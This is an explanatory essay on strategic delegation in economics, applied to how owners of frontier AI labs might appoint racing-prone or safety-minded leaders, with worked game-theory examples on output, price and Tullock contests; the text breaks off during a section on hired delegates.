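# Strategic delegation in AI races: appointing aggressive or cautious lab leaders

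## How an appointment can work as a commitment

In strategic delegation, an owner appoints someone whose aims or beliefs differ from the owner's, so that rivals will expect different behaviour and adjust to it. Economists developed the idea for ordinary firms, where shareholders appoint a manager. It applies equally to the race between frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In these labs, a board or a group of controlling investors chooses the person who decides how fast to develop and how much effort to put into safety.

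An owner may gain by appointing a leader whose goals differ from the owner's, because the rival forms a view of what the new leader will do and acts on that view. If the rival's behaviour were fixed, the owner could do no better than a faithful leader, one who weighs success and disaster exactly as the owner does, because that leader would pick the best available action for the owner. Similarly, an owner who wanted profit would want a manager who wanted profit, since anyone else would sooner or later give up profit for something else.

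### Schelling on handing over a decision

The underlying argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Simply claiming that $16,000 is the limit would not convince the seller. The buyer could instead make a binding public bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The buyer would walk away rather than pay it, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

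Appointing an agent can commit the owner to a position, and Schelling described two ways this can happen. The owner can give the agent instructions that nobody can change during the negotiation. For example, a board might authorise its buyer to pay at most $16,000 and then be unable to meet again for months. The agent can also have incentives of its own. An insurance company's threat to sue over a car accident is more credible than a private driver's, because the company has a reputation to maintain for future accidents.

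The idea of strategic delegation grew out of that second route. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) treated delegation as a strategic move. Putting a "military commander of known motivation" in charge makes a threatened response believable, even when the government itself might not carry it out once the threat had failed. It can therefore be rational to "select irrational partners or agents". Delegation can also make a promise believable. Schelling had heard of businesses in countries without a strong tradition of commercial honesty that deliberately took a few partners or directors from a culture where fair dealing was considered normal.

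He also gave a numerical example. A rival moves first and picks I or II. The owner's side then answers with i or ii. A third person, the agent, has no say at first but receives a payoff from each outcome.

| | Rival picks I | Rival picks II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Answer i** | owner 5, rival 3, agent 2 | owner 0, rival 2, agent 1 |
| **Answer ii** | owner 0, rival 4, agent 1 | owner 1, rival 5, agent 0 |

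Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last move first and then the move before it. Suppose the owner moves last. If the rival has picked I, the owner's best response (the choice that serves a player best given what the other does) is i, which gives the owner 5 instead of 0. If the rival has picked II, the best response is ii, which gives the owner 1 instead of 0. The rival foresees both responses and picks II, because it gets 5 from II and only 3 from I. The owner therefore gets 1.

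If the owner publicly and irrevocably gives the last move to the agent, the agent will choose i whatever the rival has done, because i gives the agent 2 rather than 1 after I, and 1 rather than 0 after II. The rival therefore picks I, which gives it 3 rather than the 2 it would get from II, and the owner gets 5. Even if the owner has to pay the agent's 2 out of that 5, the owner keeps 3, compared with 1 from deciding in person.

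If the rival picks II, the agent answers i, and the owner gets 0 when another answer would have given 1. The appointment is valuable only because the agent is willing to do this. As long as the rival believes the agent would answer i, it never picks II, and the owner loses nothing. If the rival doesn't notice the appointment, or doubts it, the rival may pick II, and the owner has then left the decision to an agent who will choose the worse answer.

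### The two-stage game

Competing firms seldom take turns. When they choose at about the same time, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines as a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Each strategy is then a best response to the others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about sitting together, so that meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

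Two more terms describe how one side's best response changes with the other side's choice. Choices are strategic substitutes when more from one side makes the other want to do less. Output is the usual example. In the textbook case of two firms and a straight-line demand curve, each extra unit from one firm leads the other to produce half a unit less. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) uses this case as a point of comparison. Choices are strategic complements when more from one side makes the other want to do more, as when one petrol station's price cut prompts a cut across the road.

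The game of strategic delegation has two stages. In the appointment stage, each owner picks a manager, and everyone then learns who the managers are and what they want. In the second stage, the managers compete, each pursuing his or her own aims, and the outcome determines the owners' payoffs. We can again solve the game by backward induction. We first find the equilibrium that each possible pair of managers would reach, then work out which manager each owner would want, given the other owner's choice.

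An owner can create the difference in aims through a contract, such as a bonus for market share, or by appointing a chief executive who hates losing ground. Ritz regards the two as substitutes, though he adds that character is much harder to trace in data. Pay contracts are also more visible than a person's convictions, which no disclosure rule covers. Claude and Tidball (2019), in *Managerial incentives and polluting inputs under imperfect competition*, point out that disclosure rules usually make the incentives in pay contracts common knowledge.

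A little calculus shows when an owner gains. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two firms' actions, for instance their speeds of development, and let π₁ be the first owner's payoff. Let s₂ be the slope of the rival's best response, meaning how much the rival adds when the first firm adds one unit. If the first owner's manager does slightly more than a faithful one would, the owner's payoff changes, per unit of extra action, by

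∂π₁/∂x₁ + (∂π₁/∂x₂) × s₂.

The first term is the direct effect, which a faithful manager has already set to zero. The remaining term is the effect of the rival's action on the owner, multiplied by the rival's reaction. If the rival does not react, s₂ is zero and the owner can do no better than to appoint a faithful manager. Ritz finds the same in a model where owners may reward managers for market share. Owners in that model depart from a pure profit contract because the rival manager's best response has a nonzero slope.

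In a race, a faster rival normally hurts the owner. If rivals slow down when they face a faster opponent, the product is positive, and the owner gains from a racing-prone leader, one who chooses more speed or less safety than a faithful leader would in the same position. If rivals speed up in response, the product is negative. The owner then gains from a safety-minded leader, who chooses less speed or more safety, because restraint by one lab leads its rivals to show some restraint too. The choice of leader therefore depends on how rivals respond, and the owner's own taste for risk does not settle it.

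The formula covers only small departures from the faithful leader, and it holds the other owner's appointment fixed even though that owner is making the same calculation. In the classic oligopoly results of the 1980s, for example, firms that compete on output all hire aggressive managers and all earn less than they would have if they had all hired faithful ones.

### Ordinary reasons to hire a manager

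Most appointments can be explained without commitment. Owners hire managers because managers have skills, time and information that owners lack. The usual worry is the agency problem, which arises when the manager may want something else and the owner may not be able to tell. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision aids, traces the point to Jensen and Meckling, who argued in 1976 that delegation saves the owner's attention but creates risk when aims diverge and behaviour is costly to monitor. Dessein added in 2002 that handing a decision to a better-informed agent benefits the owner only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the owner's.

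In that literature, a difference between the owner's and the manager's goals harms the owner, who uses incentive pay and monitoring to reduce it. Claude and Tidball mention luxurious offices, company jets and pet projects as typical symptoms. They then assume that the owner has solved all such problems, so that they can study the strategic motive alone. In strategic delegation, the owner wants the manager's goals to differ. Dessein would advise choosing the candidate whose goals are closest to the owner's, but under the formula above, the best candidate's goals differ from the owner's in a direction that depends on the rivals.

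Real appointments can involve both at once. A leader whose appetite for growth makes rivals cautious may also spend the owner's money on growth that no rival notices. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the owner would still want this person if no rival ever learned of the appointment. If so, the owner is hiring for ability or shared aims; if not, the motive is strategic. Outsiders can rarely answer that question. A board that picks a bold chief executive may hope that competitors will back off, or it may favor bold action itself.

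### Labs as single decision-makers

In formal models of an AI race, several labs or states each trade speed against safety. The first to succeed gains most, and a disaster at one lab may hurt all of them. Roussel and colleagues describe safety as a tax on capability, since checks and staged releases lower the risk but slow progress. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines a contest for commercial leadership with a shared danger. Each lab considers only its own part of that danger when it decides to speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a starker case, in which the race to artificial general intelligence is close to winner-takes-all and the risk of catastrophe is global.

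How much a lab minds losing also matters. An early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, represents this with a number from 0 to 1 called enmity. At 0, a rival's success is as good for the lab as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. A lab in the model can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, but this encourages its competitors to cut theirs.

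Such models usually treat each lab as one decision-maker with one set of aims. Gan's labs each maximise a single payoff, as do the two profit-seeking firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Roussel and colleagues, whose players are states, acknowledge that treating nations as rational actors is a simplification, since policy comes from many people inside each nation who are playing games of their own. For many purposes, such as studying how the number of competitors affects safety, a modeller can reasonably ignore how decisions are made inside each lab.

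Treating each lab as a single decision-maker leaves out the first stage of the appointment game, in which the owner chooses a leader. A race model starts from values such as each lab's enmity towards its rivals, its patience, and its estimate of how bad a disaster would be. With a single decision-maker, these are fixed. In a company with an owner and a leader, they depend at least partly on the leader, so the owner can change them by appointing someone else. The effect could be considerable. Fudenberg and Koh show that greater patience (a lower discount rate) favours mutual restraint over racing. They also note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted society's losses from a disaster as well as their own. In principle, a board could appoint a leader who is patient or who counts those wider losses, even if its investors are impatient and ignore society's losses.

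Treating a lab as a single decision-maker can also lead to wrong conclusions about its owner's motives. If the owner made all the decisions, racing would show that the owner was willing to take the risk. But when owners appoint leaders, a lab may race because a cautious owner chose a leader inclined to race and expected rivals to back down. A lab may also hold back even though its investors care only about returns, because they expected a safety-minded leader to lead rivals to slow down too.

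The outcome then depends on how rival labs respond, and no general rule predicts this. When one lab holds back in Gan's main calibration, its rivals also slow down, but only partly, and Gan warns that the response depends on how the prize is structured. Rival boards can also make strategic appointments. The remaining questions are which leader a strategic owner would choose, and whether a race in which every owner chooses this way would be safer or more dangerous than one between faithful leaders.

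## Why output competition rewards aggressive managers and price competition restrained ones

Economists answered both questions for ordinary firms in the mid-1980s, and the answers depended on how the firms compete. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, pointed out that when firms affect one another, the firm that aims for maximum profit does not necessarily earn the most. One of his examples is a monopolist facing a possible entrant, which would profit from entering only if the monopolist did not fight. Once the entrant has arrived, fighting costs the monopolist more than sharing the market, so a profit-maximising monopolist shares it. The entrant foresees this and enters. If the monopolist's managers would fight regardless of the cost, the entrant stays out and the monopolist keeps its profits.

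*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) study markets where every owner can appoint an aggressive or restrained manager. Owners reward aggression when managers choose how much to produce, which moves the firms closer to perfect competition. If managers set prices instead, owners reward restraint, and the firms end up closer to collusion.

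### A manager who ignores part of the cost

In the model, the owner pays the manager according to

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales,

where sales means revenue. A manager with α = 1 is faithful. If α is below 1, the manager gets some credit for revenue even when the cost of earning it wipes out the profit. If α is above 1, the weight on sales is negative, and the manager loses pay for selling more at a given profit.

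Since profit is sales minus costs, the weighted sum equals sales minus α times costs. The manager therefore behaves like a profit-maximiser whose unit cost is αc instead of the true cost c. If c = 4 and α = 0.5, for example, the manager acts as if each unit cost 2 to make.

Vickers used a slightly different contract, which rewards the manager for profit plus a bonus for each unit sold, but a bonus of (1 − α)c per unit produces the same behaviour. Ritz notes that a manager who is too optimistic about demand acts like one with a sales bonus.

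### The output game

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 13 minus their total output, and each has a unit cost of 4. (Fershtman and Judd's model is general; these numbers just keep the arithmetic simple.) We start with the second stage, where the managers already have their contracts. Firm 1's manager chooses output q₁ to maximise (13 − q₁ − q₂ − 4α₁) × q₁, which gives the best response

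q₁ = (13 − 4α₁ − q₂) / 2.

Firm 1's best response has a slope of −½, so outputs are strategic substitutes. Firm 2's best response has the same form, and solving the two together gives q₁ = (13 − 8α₁ + 4α₂) / 3. With two faithful managers, each firm produces 3, the price is 7, and each owner earns 3 × 3 = 9.

Now we can go back to the appointment stage. Owner 1 cares only about true profit, which is the margin of price over the true cost, (1 + 4α₁ + 4α₂) / 3, multiplied by q₁. Maximising this over α₁ gives

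α₁ = (11 − 4α₂) / 16.

If owner 2 keeps a faithful manager (α₂ = 1), owner 1's best choice is α₁ = 0.4375. Firm 1's manager then acts as if each unit costs 1.75 and produces 4.5 units. Firm 2's manager cuts output to 2.25, and the price falls to 6.25. Owner 1 earns 10.125 and owner 2 earns 5.06.

Owner 1 gains only because firm 2 cuts its output. If firm 2 had kept producing 3, the price would have been 5.5 and owner 1 would have earned 6.75, less than the 9 a faithful manager would have earned.

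But owner 2 can do the same calculation. When both owners delegate this way, each sets α = 0.55. Both managers act as if a unit cost 2.2, each firm produces 3.6, and the price drops to 5.8. Each owner earns 6.48.

| Owner 1's profit, owner 2's profit | Owner 2 hires a faithful manager | Owner 2 rewards sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Owner 1 hires a faithful manager** | 9, 9 | 5.06, 10.125 |
| **Owner 1 rewards sales** | 10.125, 5.06 | 6.48, 6.48 |

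This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better with one choice whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it. An owner can't escape it alone, because going back to a faithful manager while the rival keeps α at 0.55 would cut that owner's profit from 6.48 to 5.76.

Consumers gain from the owners' dilemma. Their surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay, rises 44%, from 18 to 25.92. This increase of 7.92 exceeds the owners' combined loss of 5.04. The result depends on extra output being good for buyers, so it does not automatically carry over to a race in which extra speed might put outsiders at risk.

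### The price game

When firms set prices, the same contract has the opposite use. Suppose the two products differ, so that a firm charging slightly more keeps most of its customers. Firm 1 sells 24 − 3p₁ + 2p₂ units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, firm 2's demand mirrors this, and a unit again costs 4. A faithful manager's best response is

p₁ = 6 + p₂ / 3.

If the rival raises its price by 3, this manager raises the price by 1, because some of the rival's customers switch over and the extra demand makes a higher price profitable. Two faithful managers each charge 9, sell 15 units and earn 75.

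Under price competition, an aggressive manager would hurt the owner, because the rival would answer a price cut with one of its own. The owner prefers a manager who charges more than a faithful one would, and can bring this about by setting α above 1. If only owner 1 does so, the best α is about 1.32. Firm 1 then charges 9.71, firm 2 raises its price by less, to 9.24, and the owners earn 76.2 and 82.3 respectively. If both owners do so, each sets α at 1.33, and each firm charges 10, sells 14 units and earns 84.

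Both owners therefore gain at their customers' expense. They still earn less than they would in an outright cartel, which would charge 14 and earn 100 per firm. Fanti, Gori and Sodini confirm in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that delegation is the dominant choice for owners in both versions of the standard model, but that it makes them worse off under output competition and better off under price competition.

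In the price game, an owner who alone appoints a restrained manager gains only 1.2, while the rival, who has done nothing, gains 7.3. In the output game, the owner who alone appointed an aggressive manager gained at the rival's expense.

"Output" and "price" are only shorthand for the way rivals respond. Fanti and colleagues note that the results reverse when the products are complements, like printers and ink, because the responses then slope the other way. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, distinguished strategic substitutes from strategic complements and showed that either can arise under either kind of competition. For instance, output choices become strategic complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage. Knowing that firms compete on output is therefore not enough to determine which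 kind of manager to hire.

### The sign rule

In both games, the owner's gain from a small departure from a faithful manager has the sign of (∂π₁/∂x₂) × s₂, the effect of the rival's action on the owner multiplied by the slope of the rival's best response. This holds if the equilibrium is stable, meaning that the two sides' reactions to each other die down instead of growing.

In the output game, one more unit from the rival lowers the owner's profit by 3 at the faithful outcome, and the slope of the rival's response is −½. The product is +1.5, so the owner wants a manager who produces more. In the price game, a rise of 1 in the rival's price raises the owner's profit by 10, and the slope is ⅓. The product is again positive, so the owner wants a less aggressive manager, who will charge more.

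To avoid this switch in meaning, Princeton University's course notes *Strategic Commitment in Two-Stage Games* label every action by its aggressiveness, so that more of it always hurts the other side. Only the slope then matters. The notes recommend committing to be more aggressive if the slope is negative (the "top dog" strategy) and less aggressive if it is positive (the "puppy dog" strategy). The nicknames come from the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole.

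For the speed at which AI labs develop their systems, the full set of cases is:

| How the rival responds to more speed | A rival's speed hurts the owner | A rival's speed helps the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It slows down** | Racing-prone leader | Safety-minded leader |
| **It speeds up** | Safety-minded leader | Racing-prone leader |
| **It does not respond** | Faithful leader | Faithful leader |

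The right-hand column could apply if, say, a rival published its research and the owner's lab could build on it.

Suppose each owner is worse off when the rival lab goes faster. If each lab slows down when the other speeds up, both owners appoint racing-prone leaders. As in the output game, both labs then go faster than they would have under faithful leaders, and in a symmetric race both owners end up worse off. If each lab instead speeds up when the other does, both owners appoint safety-minded leaders, and both labs go slower, which benefits both owners. Strategic appointments can therefore make a race faster or slower even when the owners' goals are the same in both cases. A winner-take-all prize or a danger that both labs share can change how a lab responds to its rival's speed.

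The two labs may also respond differently to each other. The Princeton notes point out that one player's action can be a substitute for the other's without the reverse being true. Suppose lab A would slow down if lab B sped up, while lab B would try to match any acceleration by lab A. Lab B's owner should then want a racing-prone leader and lab A's owner a safety-minded one, even if the two owners have identical aims.

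Labs compete for customers, computing power and researchers as well as for the next breakthrough, but a board appoints one leader for all of these contests. Bulow and colleagues showed that a firm's action in one market can change a rival's strategy in another, for example by altering the firm's costs there. If an aggressive leader makes rivals back off in the market for computing power but starts a price war over subscriptions, the board has to weigh both effects.

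A faithful leader is rarely exactly the best choice. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion of a player's aims, some degree of that distortion benefits the player. The benefit may be very small, though, and the theorem does not show which direction of distortion a board should choose.

### Contracts on market share and relative profit

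Sales bonuses make a manager more aggressive by a fixed amount, whatever the rival does. Other contracts also change how strongly the manager reacts to the rival, which affects how much the rival's owner can gain by appointing an aggressive manager.

A market-share contract rewards the manager for profit and for the firm's share of total sales. Ritz found that its best-response curve is flatter than a sales contract's around the equilibrium, so the manager cuts output less when the rival expands. A relative-profit contract rewards the firm's own profit plus θ times the rival's profit. If θ is negative, the manager gains from hurting the rival. Extra output lowers the price on everything the rival sells, so it hurts a large rival more than a small one. This makes the manager less willing to cut output when the rival grows, which also flattens the best-response curve.

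In the output example, when both owners choose their contracts strategically, each firm produces 9 / (3 + s), where s is the slope of the rival manager's best response. If that response is flatter, each owner gains less from aggression, so both appoint less aggressive managers.

| Contract for both managers | Slope of response | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
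| Profit and sales | −0.50 | 3.60 | 5.80 | 6.48 |
| Profit and market share | −0.41 | 3.48 | 6.04 | 7.10 |
| Own and rival's profit (θ = −⅓) | −0.33 | 3.38 | 6.25 | 7.59 |

Under all three contracts, the owners earn less than the 9 they would earn with faithful managers. Paying managers to beat a rival leads to softer competition than paying them for sales, because a manager who can't easily be made to cut output gives the other owner less reason to make their own manager aggressive. Ritz also let owners choose the type of contract before setting its terms, and found that an owner does better with the market-share contract than the sales contract whichever one the rival picks. With linear demand and identical costs, a firm using the market-share contract takes about 56% of the market from one using the sales contract.

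Ritz found market-share targets in the 2004 shareholder documents of General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. General Motors' managers had themselves recommended "very aggressive performance targets". None of the firms he examined paid managers on relative profit, even though that contract is the best for owners in the table above.

For AI labs, this suggests that a board should consider how a candidate reacts to rivals as well as how fast the candidate wants to go. Two leaders might plan the same pace, but one might slow down whenever a competitor speeds up while the other sticks to the plan. Rival boards have much more reason to appoint a more aggressive leader when facing the one who slows down, because their labs can gain by speeding up.

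Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, showed that with linear demand and constant unit costs, owners who use the relative-profit contract reach the same prices and outputs whether their managers both set prices, both set quantities, or one sets a price and the other a quantity. In their example, production costs nothing and firm 1's demand is 1 − p₁ + zp₂, with the prices swapped for firm 2. The results for z = 0.5 are as follows.

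| | Price | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful managers set prices | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Faithful managers set outputs | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| Relative-profit managers set either | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.469 |

The contracts behind the last row depend on whether managers set prices or outputs. If they set prices, each owner puts a weight of +⅓ on the rival's profit, which makes the manager reluctant to undercut. If they set outputs, the weight is −0.2, so the manager gains from taking the rival's business. Between faithful managers, price competition is fiercer than output competition. Delegation makes price competition less fierce and output competition fiercer, until they are equally fierce. The weight resembles the enmity in the AI race models: it is positive for a leader who would welcome a rival's success and negative for one who would resent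 it.

Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, warn competition authorities that contracts with these positive weights can raise prices as a partial cartel or shareholdings between rivals would, even if the firms have made no agreement.

Miller and Pazgal explain the equivalence by treating each owner as choosing a point on the rival manager's response line. If contracts can produce the relevant lines under both kinds of competition, the owners face the same options and choose the same point. Sales contracts can't do this because they shift a manager's line without changing its slope, so the difference between output and price competition remains.

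Miller and Pazgal show that if owners can set both the level and the slope of their managers' responses, any combination of positive prices and outputs that fits the demand curves can be an equilibrium. For any such outcome, each owner can give a manager a response line that makes it the best point available to the other owner, so the theory no longer gives a definite prediction about prices or outputs. Real boards have fewer options, since they choose among a few candidates and can't set the level and slope of a candidate's responses separately. But any confident prediction about strategic appointments depends on assumptions about which kinds of leader are available.

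### What the results assume

In the basic model, the two managers act at the same time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, instead have managers choose output one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. The owner whose manager moves first does best with a faithful manager, because that manager's visible output already influences the rival and an altered contract would add nothing. Owners whose managers move later do choose aggressive ones, and they offer larger bonuses the later their managers move.

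In the output example, with Vickers's bonus per unit, the firm that moves first produces 3 and earns 4.5, while the second produces 4.5 and earns 6.75. If both managers had been faithful, the first firm would have earned 10.125 and the second 5.06. Delegation thus makes moving first a disadvantage, because the first manager expects an aggressive reply and produces less.

The example also assumes that everyone knows the costs when the owners write the contracts. Fershtman and Judd found that uncertainty about costs makes owners depart less from pure profit incentives, while a stronger correlation between the two firms' costs makes them depart more. Suppose each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 2 or 6, independently of the other's, and both managers learn both costs before producing. The equilibrium weight on profit then rises from 0.55 to about 0.71. If the two firms always have the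 same cost, it is 0.68. A sales contract encourages the manager to ignore a fixed fraction of the cost, so the added incentive to produce is strongest when costs are high and extra output is worth least. A board hiring a bold leader for an uncertain technology faces a similar difficulty if the leader's boldness doesn't adjust to what the lab learns.

In the standard models, owners offer managers a take-it-or-leave-it linear contract, with fixed weights on a few measures of performance. Ritz assumes that managers compete for the job and that the owner adjusts the fixed salary until total pay matches what the manager could get elsewhere, so an aggressive manager costs no more than a faithful one. Fanti and colleagues instead let managers bargain over the size of their sales bonus. Depending on the manager's bargaining power and on how similar the products are, owners may then prefer not to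 delegate at all, which can remove the prisoner's dilemma. They obtain similar results when a board partly under the manager's influence sets the contract. A founder with strong bargaining power over the board may therefore be a less useful commitment than the basic model implies, because the owner can't choose how aggressive that founder will be.

Finally, both owners' choices must be common knowledge before the managers act. Each side has to know the other manager's incentives, know that the other side knows its own, and so on. In the output example, if firm 2's manager believed firm 1 had a faithful manager, firm 2 would still produce 3, and owner 1 would lose by hiring an aggressive one.

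## Races for a single prize, and the effect of overconfident leaders

A race to build the first system of some new kind is more like a lawsuit or a bid for a government contract than a market in which every firm sells something. Only one side wins, and every side has spent its money by then. Economists call this a contest. The sign rule for appointments still applies, so we need to know how a lab responds when its rivals try harder. This section considers only the prize and the cost of pursuing it, leaving danger for later.

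### The Tullock contest

In the version that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, a contestant's chance of winning equals its own effort divided by everyone's total effort. A lab that contributes 30 out of 100 units of effort wins 30% of the time. If the prize is worth V, the lab spends x and its rivals together spend Y, the lab's expected profit is

V × x / (x + Y) − x.

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1, so the best response is

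x = √(V × Y) − Y.

This curve first rises and then falls. When the rivals spend very little, the lab can win most of the time with a small effort, and it spends more as they do to keep up. Once the rivals' total passes a quarter of the prize, an extra dollar raises the lab's chance of winning too little to be worth spending, and the lab cuts back. The slope of the curve is ½ × √(V / Y) − 1.

With n identical labs, each spends (n − 1)V / n² in equilibrium, so each faces a rival total of Y = (n − 1)²V / n². Putting this into the slope gives

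(2 − n) / (2(n − 1)).

The slope of a lab's best-response curve is 0 with two labs, −1/4 with three and −3/8 with five. With two equal labs, each faces a rival spending V/4, where the curve peaks, so a small increase in the rival's spending has almost no effect on how much the lab wants to spend.

An owner whose one equal rival has a faithful leader therefore gains nothing by appointing a racing-prone leader. Suppose the prize is worth 900. Two faithful leaders spend 225 each, and each owner expects a profit of 225. If one owner appoints a leader who acts as if the prize were worth 1,200, that leader spends 294. The rival cuts its spending only to 220, and the owner's expected profit falls to 220.

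Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved that this holds for large departures as well as small ones, as long as extra effort never brings increasing returns. It can fail if a small lead in effort has a large effect on the odds of winning. In an example he cites from Baye and Shin, the chance of winning depends on effort raised to a power between about 1.4 and 2, and a player can gain by committing to something other than the equilibrium effort.

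### Three or more labs

With more than two labs, rivals do reduce their effort in response to a racing-prone leader, so the motive to appoint one returns. *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests* (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2002) applies the contract from the output game to a Tullock contest. The prize is a fixed volume of sales, and the firms compete for shares of it. A manager whose contract puts a weight of α on profit counts only a fraction α of the firm's contest costs.

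Suppose three labs compete for the prize of 900. With faithful leaders, each spends 200 and earns 100. If only one owner delegates strategically, the best α is 2/3. That owner's leader spends 337.5, each rival cuts back to 168.75, and the owner earns 112.5. When all three owners delegate strategically, each lab spends 240 and earns 60, so the owners face the same prisoner's dilemma as in the output game.

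| Equal labs | Slope of response | Equilibrium α | Share of prize spent, faithful leaders | Share of prize spent, strategic leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.83 | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | −0.38 | 0.85 | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | −0.44 | 0.91 | 90% | 99% |

The slope gets steeper as more labs join. But the leader each owner appoints differs most from a faithful one when there are three or four labs. With more labs than that, the difference shrinks because there is little profit left to compete for.

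Kräkel and Sliwka also found equilibria in which one owner sets α to zero, so that owner's manager ignores cost and spends so much that the other labs drop out. With three labs and a prize of 900, the manager spends 675 and the owner keeps 225. This works only if the other owners have appointed somewhat restrained managers. If those managers were too aggressive, driving them out would cost too much, and if they were too passive, the owner would earn more by sharing the prize with them. Two owners can't both set α to zero, because their managers would never stop outspending each other.

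Strategic appointments also make mergers more attractive. Four labs with faithful leaders earn 56.25 each. If two of them merge, the merged lab earns 100, less than the 112.5 they earned separately. With strategic leaders, the four labs earn 22.5 each, and a merger raises the two labs' combined earnings from 45 to 60.

These results depend on rivals' efforts adding up against each lab. Possajennikov constructed a contest where each player competes against the average effort of the others, and the slope at equilibrium is zero for any number of players. The total prize in that contest grows as players join. If extra AI labs enlarge the market as much as they crowd it, the case for racing-prone leaders may be weaker than the table suggests. How much labs learn from one another also matters. Kräkel (2004), in *R&D spillovers and strategic delegation in oligopolistic contests*, found that delegating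 is the dominant choice when firms learn nothing from each other's research, provided managers are not too expensive. When all research spills over, outcomes tend towards collusion and delegation matters less.

### Favourites and underdogs

Labs are rarely equal. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, showed that in a contest between two unequal players, the favourite (the one more likely to win) gains by committing to more effort than in the ordinary equilibrium, and the underdog gains by committing to less. This is because each player's best response rises and then falls as its rival's effort increases. The underdog faces a high-effort rival, so it is on the falling part of its curve and reduces its effort if the favourite commits to more. The favourite is on the rising part, so it has to work harder if the underdog does, but can do less if the underdog cuts back.

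Brandauer and Englmaier (2006), in *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests Between Groups*, turned this into a choice of delegates. Each of two groups sends one member into a Tullock contest, and that member may value the prize more or less than the group's median voter does. We can put an owner in the median voter's place. If the owner values the prize at v and the rival's leader values it at b, the owner's best choice is a leader who values it at

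b × v / (2b − v).

If this formula gives a negative number or a value higher than any candidate's, the owner wants the most ambitious candidate available. In the table, the favourite's owner values the prize at 150, the underdog's owner values it at 100, and no candidate values it above 300.

| Who appoints strategically | Leaders' valuations (favourite, underdog) | Spending | Owners' expected profits |
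| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 150, 100 | 36, 24 | 54, 16 |
| Favourite's owner only | 300, 100 | 56.3, 18.8 | 56.3, 6.3 |
| Underdog's owner only | 150, 75 | 33.3, 16.7 | 66.7, 16.7 |
| Both | 300, 60 | 41.7, 8.3 | 83.3, 8.3 |

Appointing a restrained leader gains the favourite's owner more than 12 but the underdog's owner less than 1, so the underdog's board might reasonably choose not to appoint one. But if the favourite has appointed an ambitious leader, the underdog's owner loses less by giving way than by competing aggressively.

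Total spending falls from 60 to 50 when both owners appoint strategically. Brandauer and Englmaier find that this fall holds generally in their model, because the underdog cuts its spending by more than the favourite raises its own. Strategic appointments thus increase total effort among three equal labs but reduce it between two unequal ones.

Even when two owners both value the prize at 100, the formula allows many equilibria besides the one in which both appoint faithful leaders. In one of them, one leader values the prize at 200 and the other at about 67. Total spending stays at 50, but the owner with the ambitious leader earns 37.5 and the other earns 12.5, instead of 25 each. A faithful leader is the best reply to a faithful rival, but a restrained leader is the best reply to an ambitious one, so each owner would like to appoint first and let the other adapt.

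Dixit found that in a contest with more than two players, a player gains by committing to extra effort if no rival has a better than even chance of winning. In a race among several labs with no such favourite, the owner of a weak lab has the same motive as the owner of a strong one to appoint a leader prone to racing. If one lab pulls far enough ahead, the owners of the others may lose that motive.

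In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) tested part of this in a laboratory contest. Favourites who moved first spent more than the equilibrium of the simultaneous game predicts, and underdogs often played the best response. Total spending was higher than when both players moved at once, as it is in the table when only the favourite's owner appoints strategically.

### Hired delegates and all-pay auctions

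In Kräkel and Sliwka's model, managers spend the firm's money. The result changes when the delegate is someone like a lawyer paid only for winning, who supplies the effort personally and collects only part of the prize. Baik and Kim introduced delegates of this kind in *Delegation in Contests* (1997). According to Schoonbeek's *A delegated agent in a winner-take-all contest* (1999), a delegate in their model receives a fixed fee plus a set fraction of the prize if the client wins, and can be more or less able than the client.

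Baik and Kim concluded that buying superior ability is an important reason to delegate. Baik's *Equilibrium contingent compensation in contests with delegation* reports that they also found that total effort falls if both sides hire delegates or if only the side that values the prize more hires one, but rises if only the side that values the prize less does.

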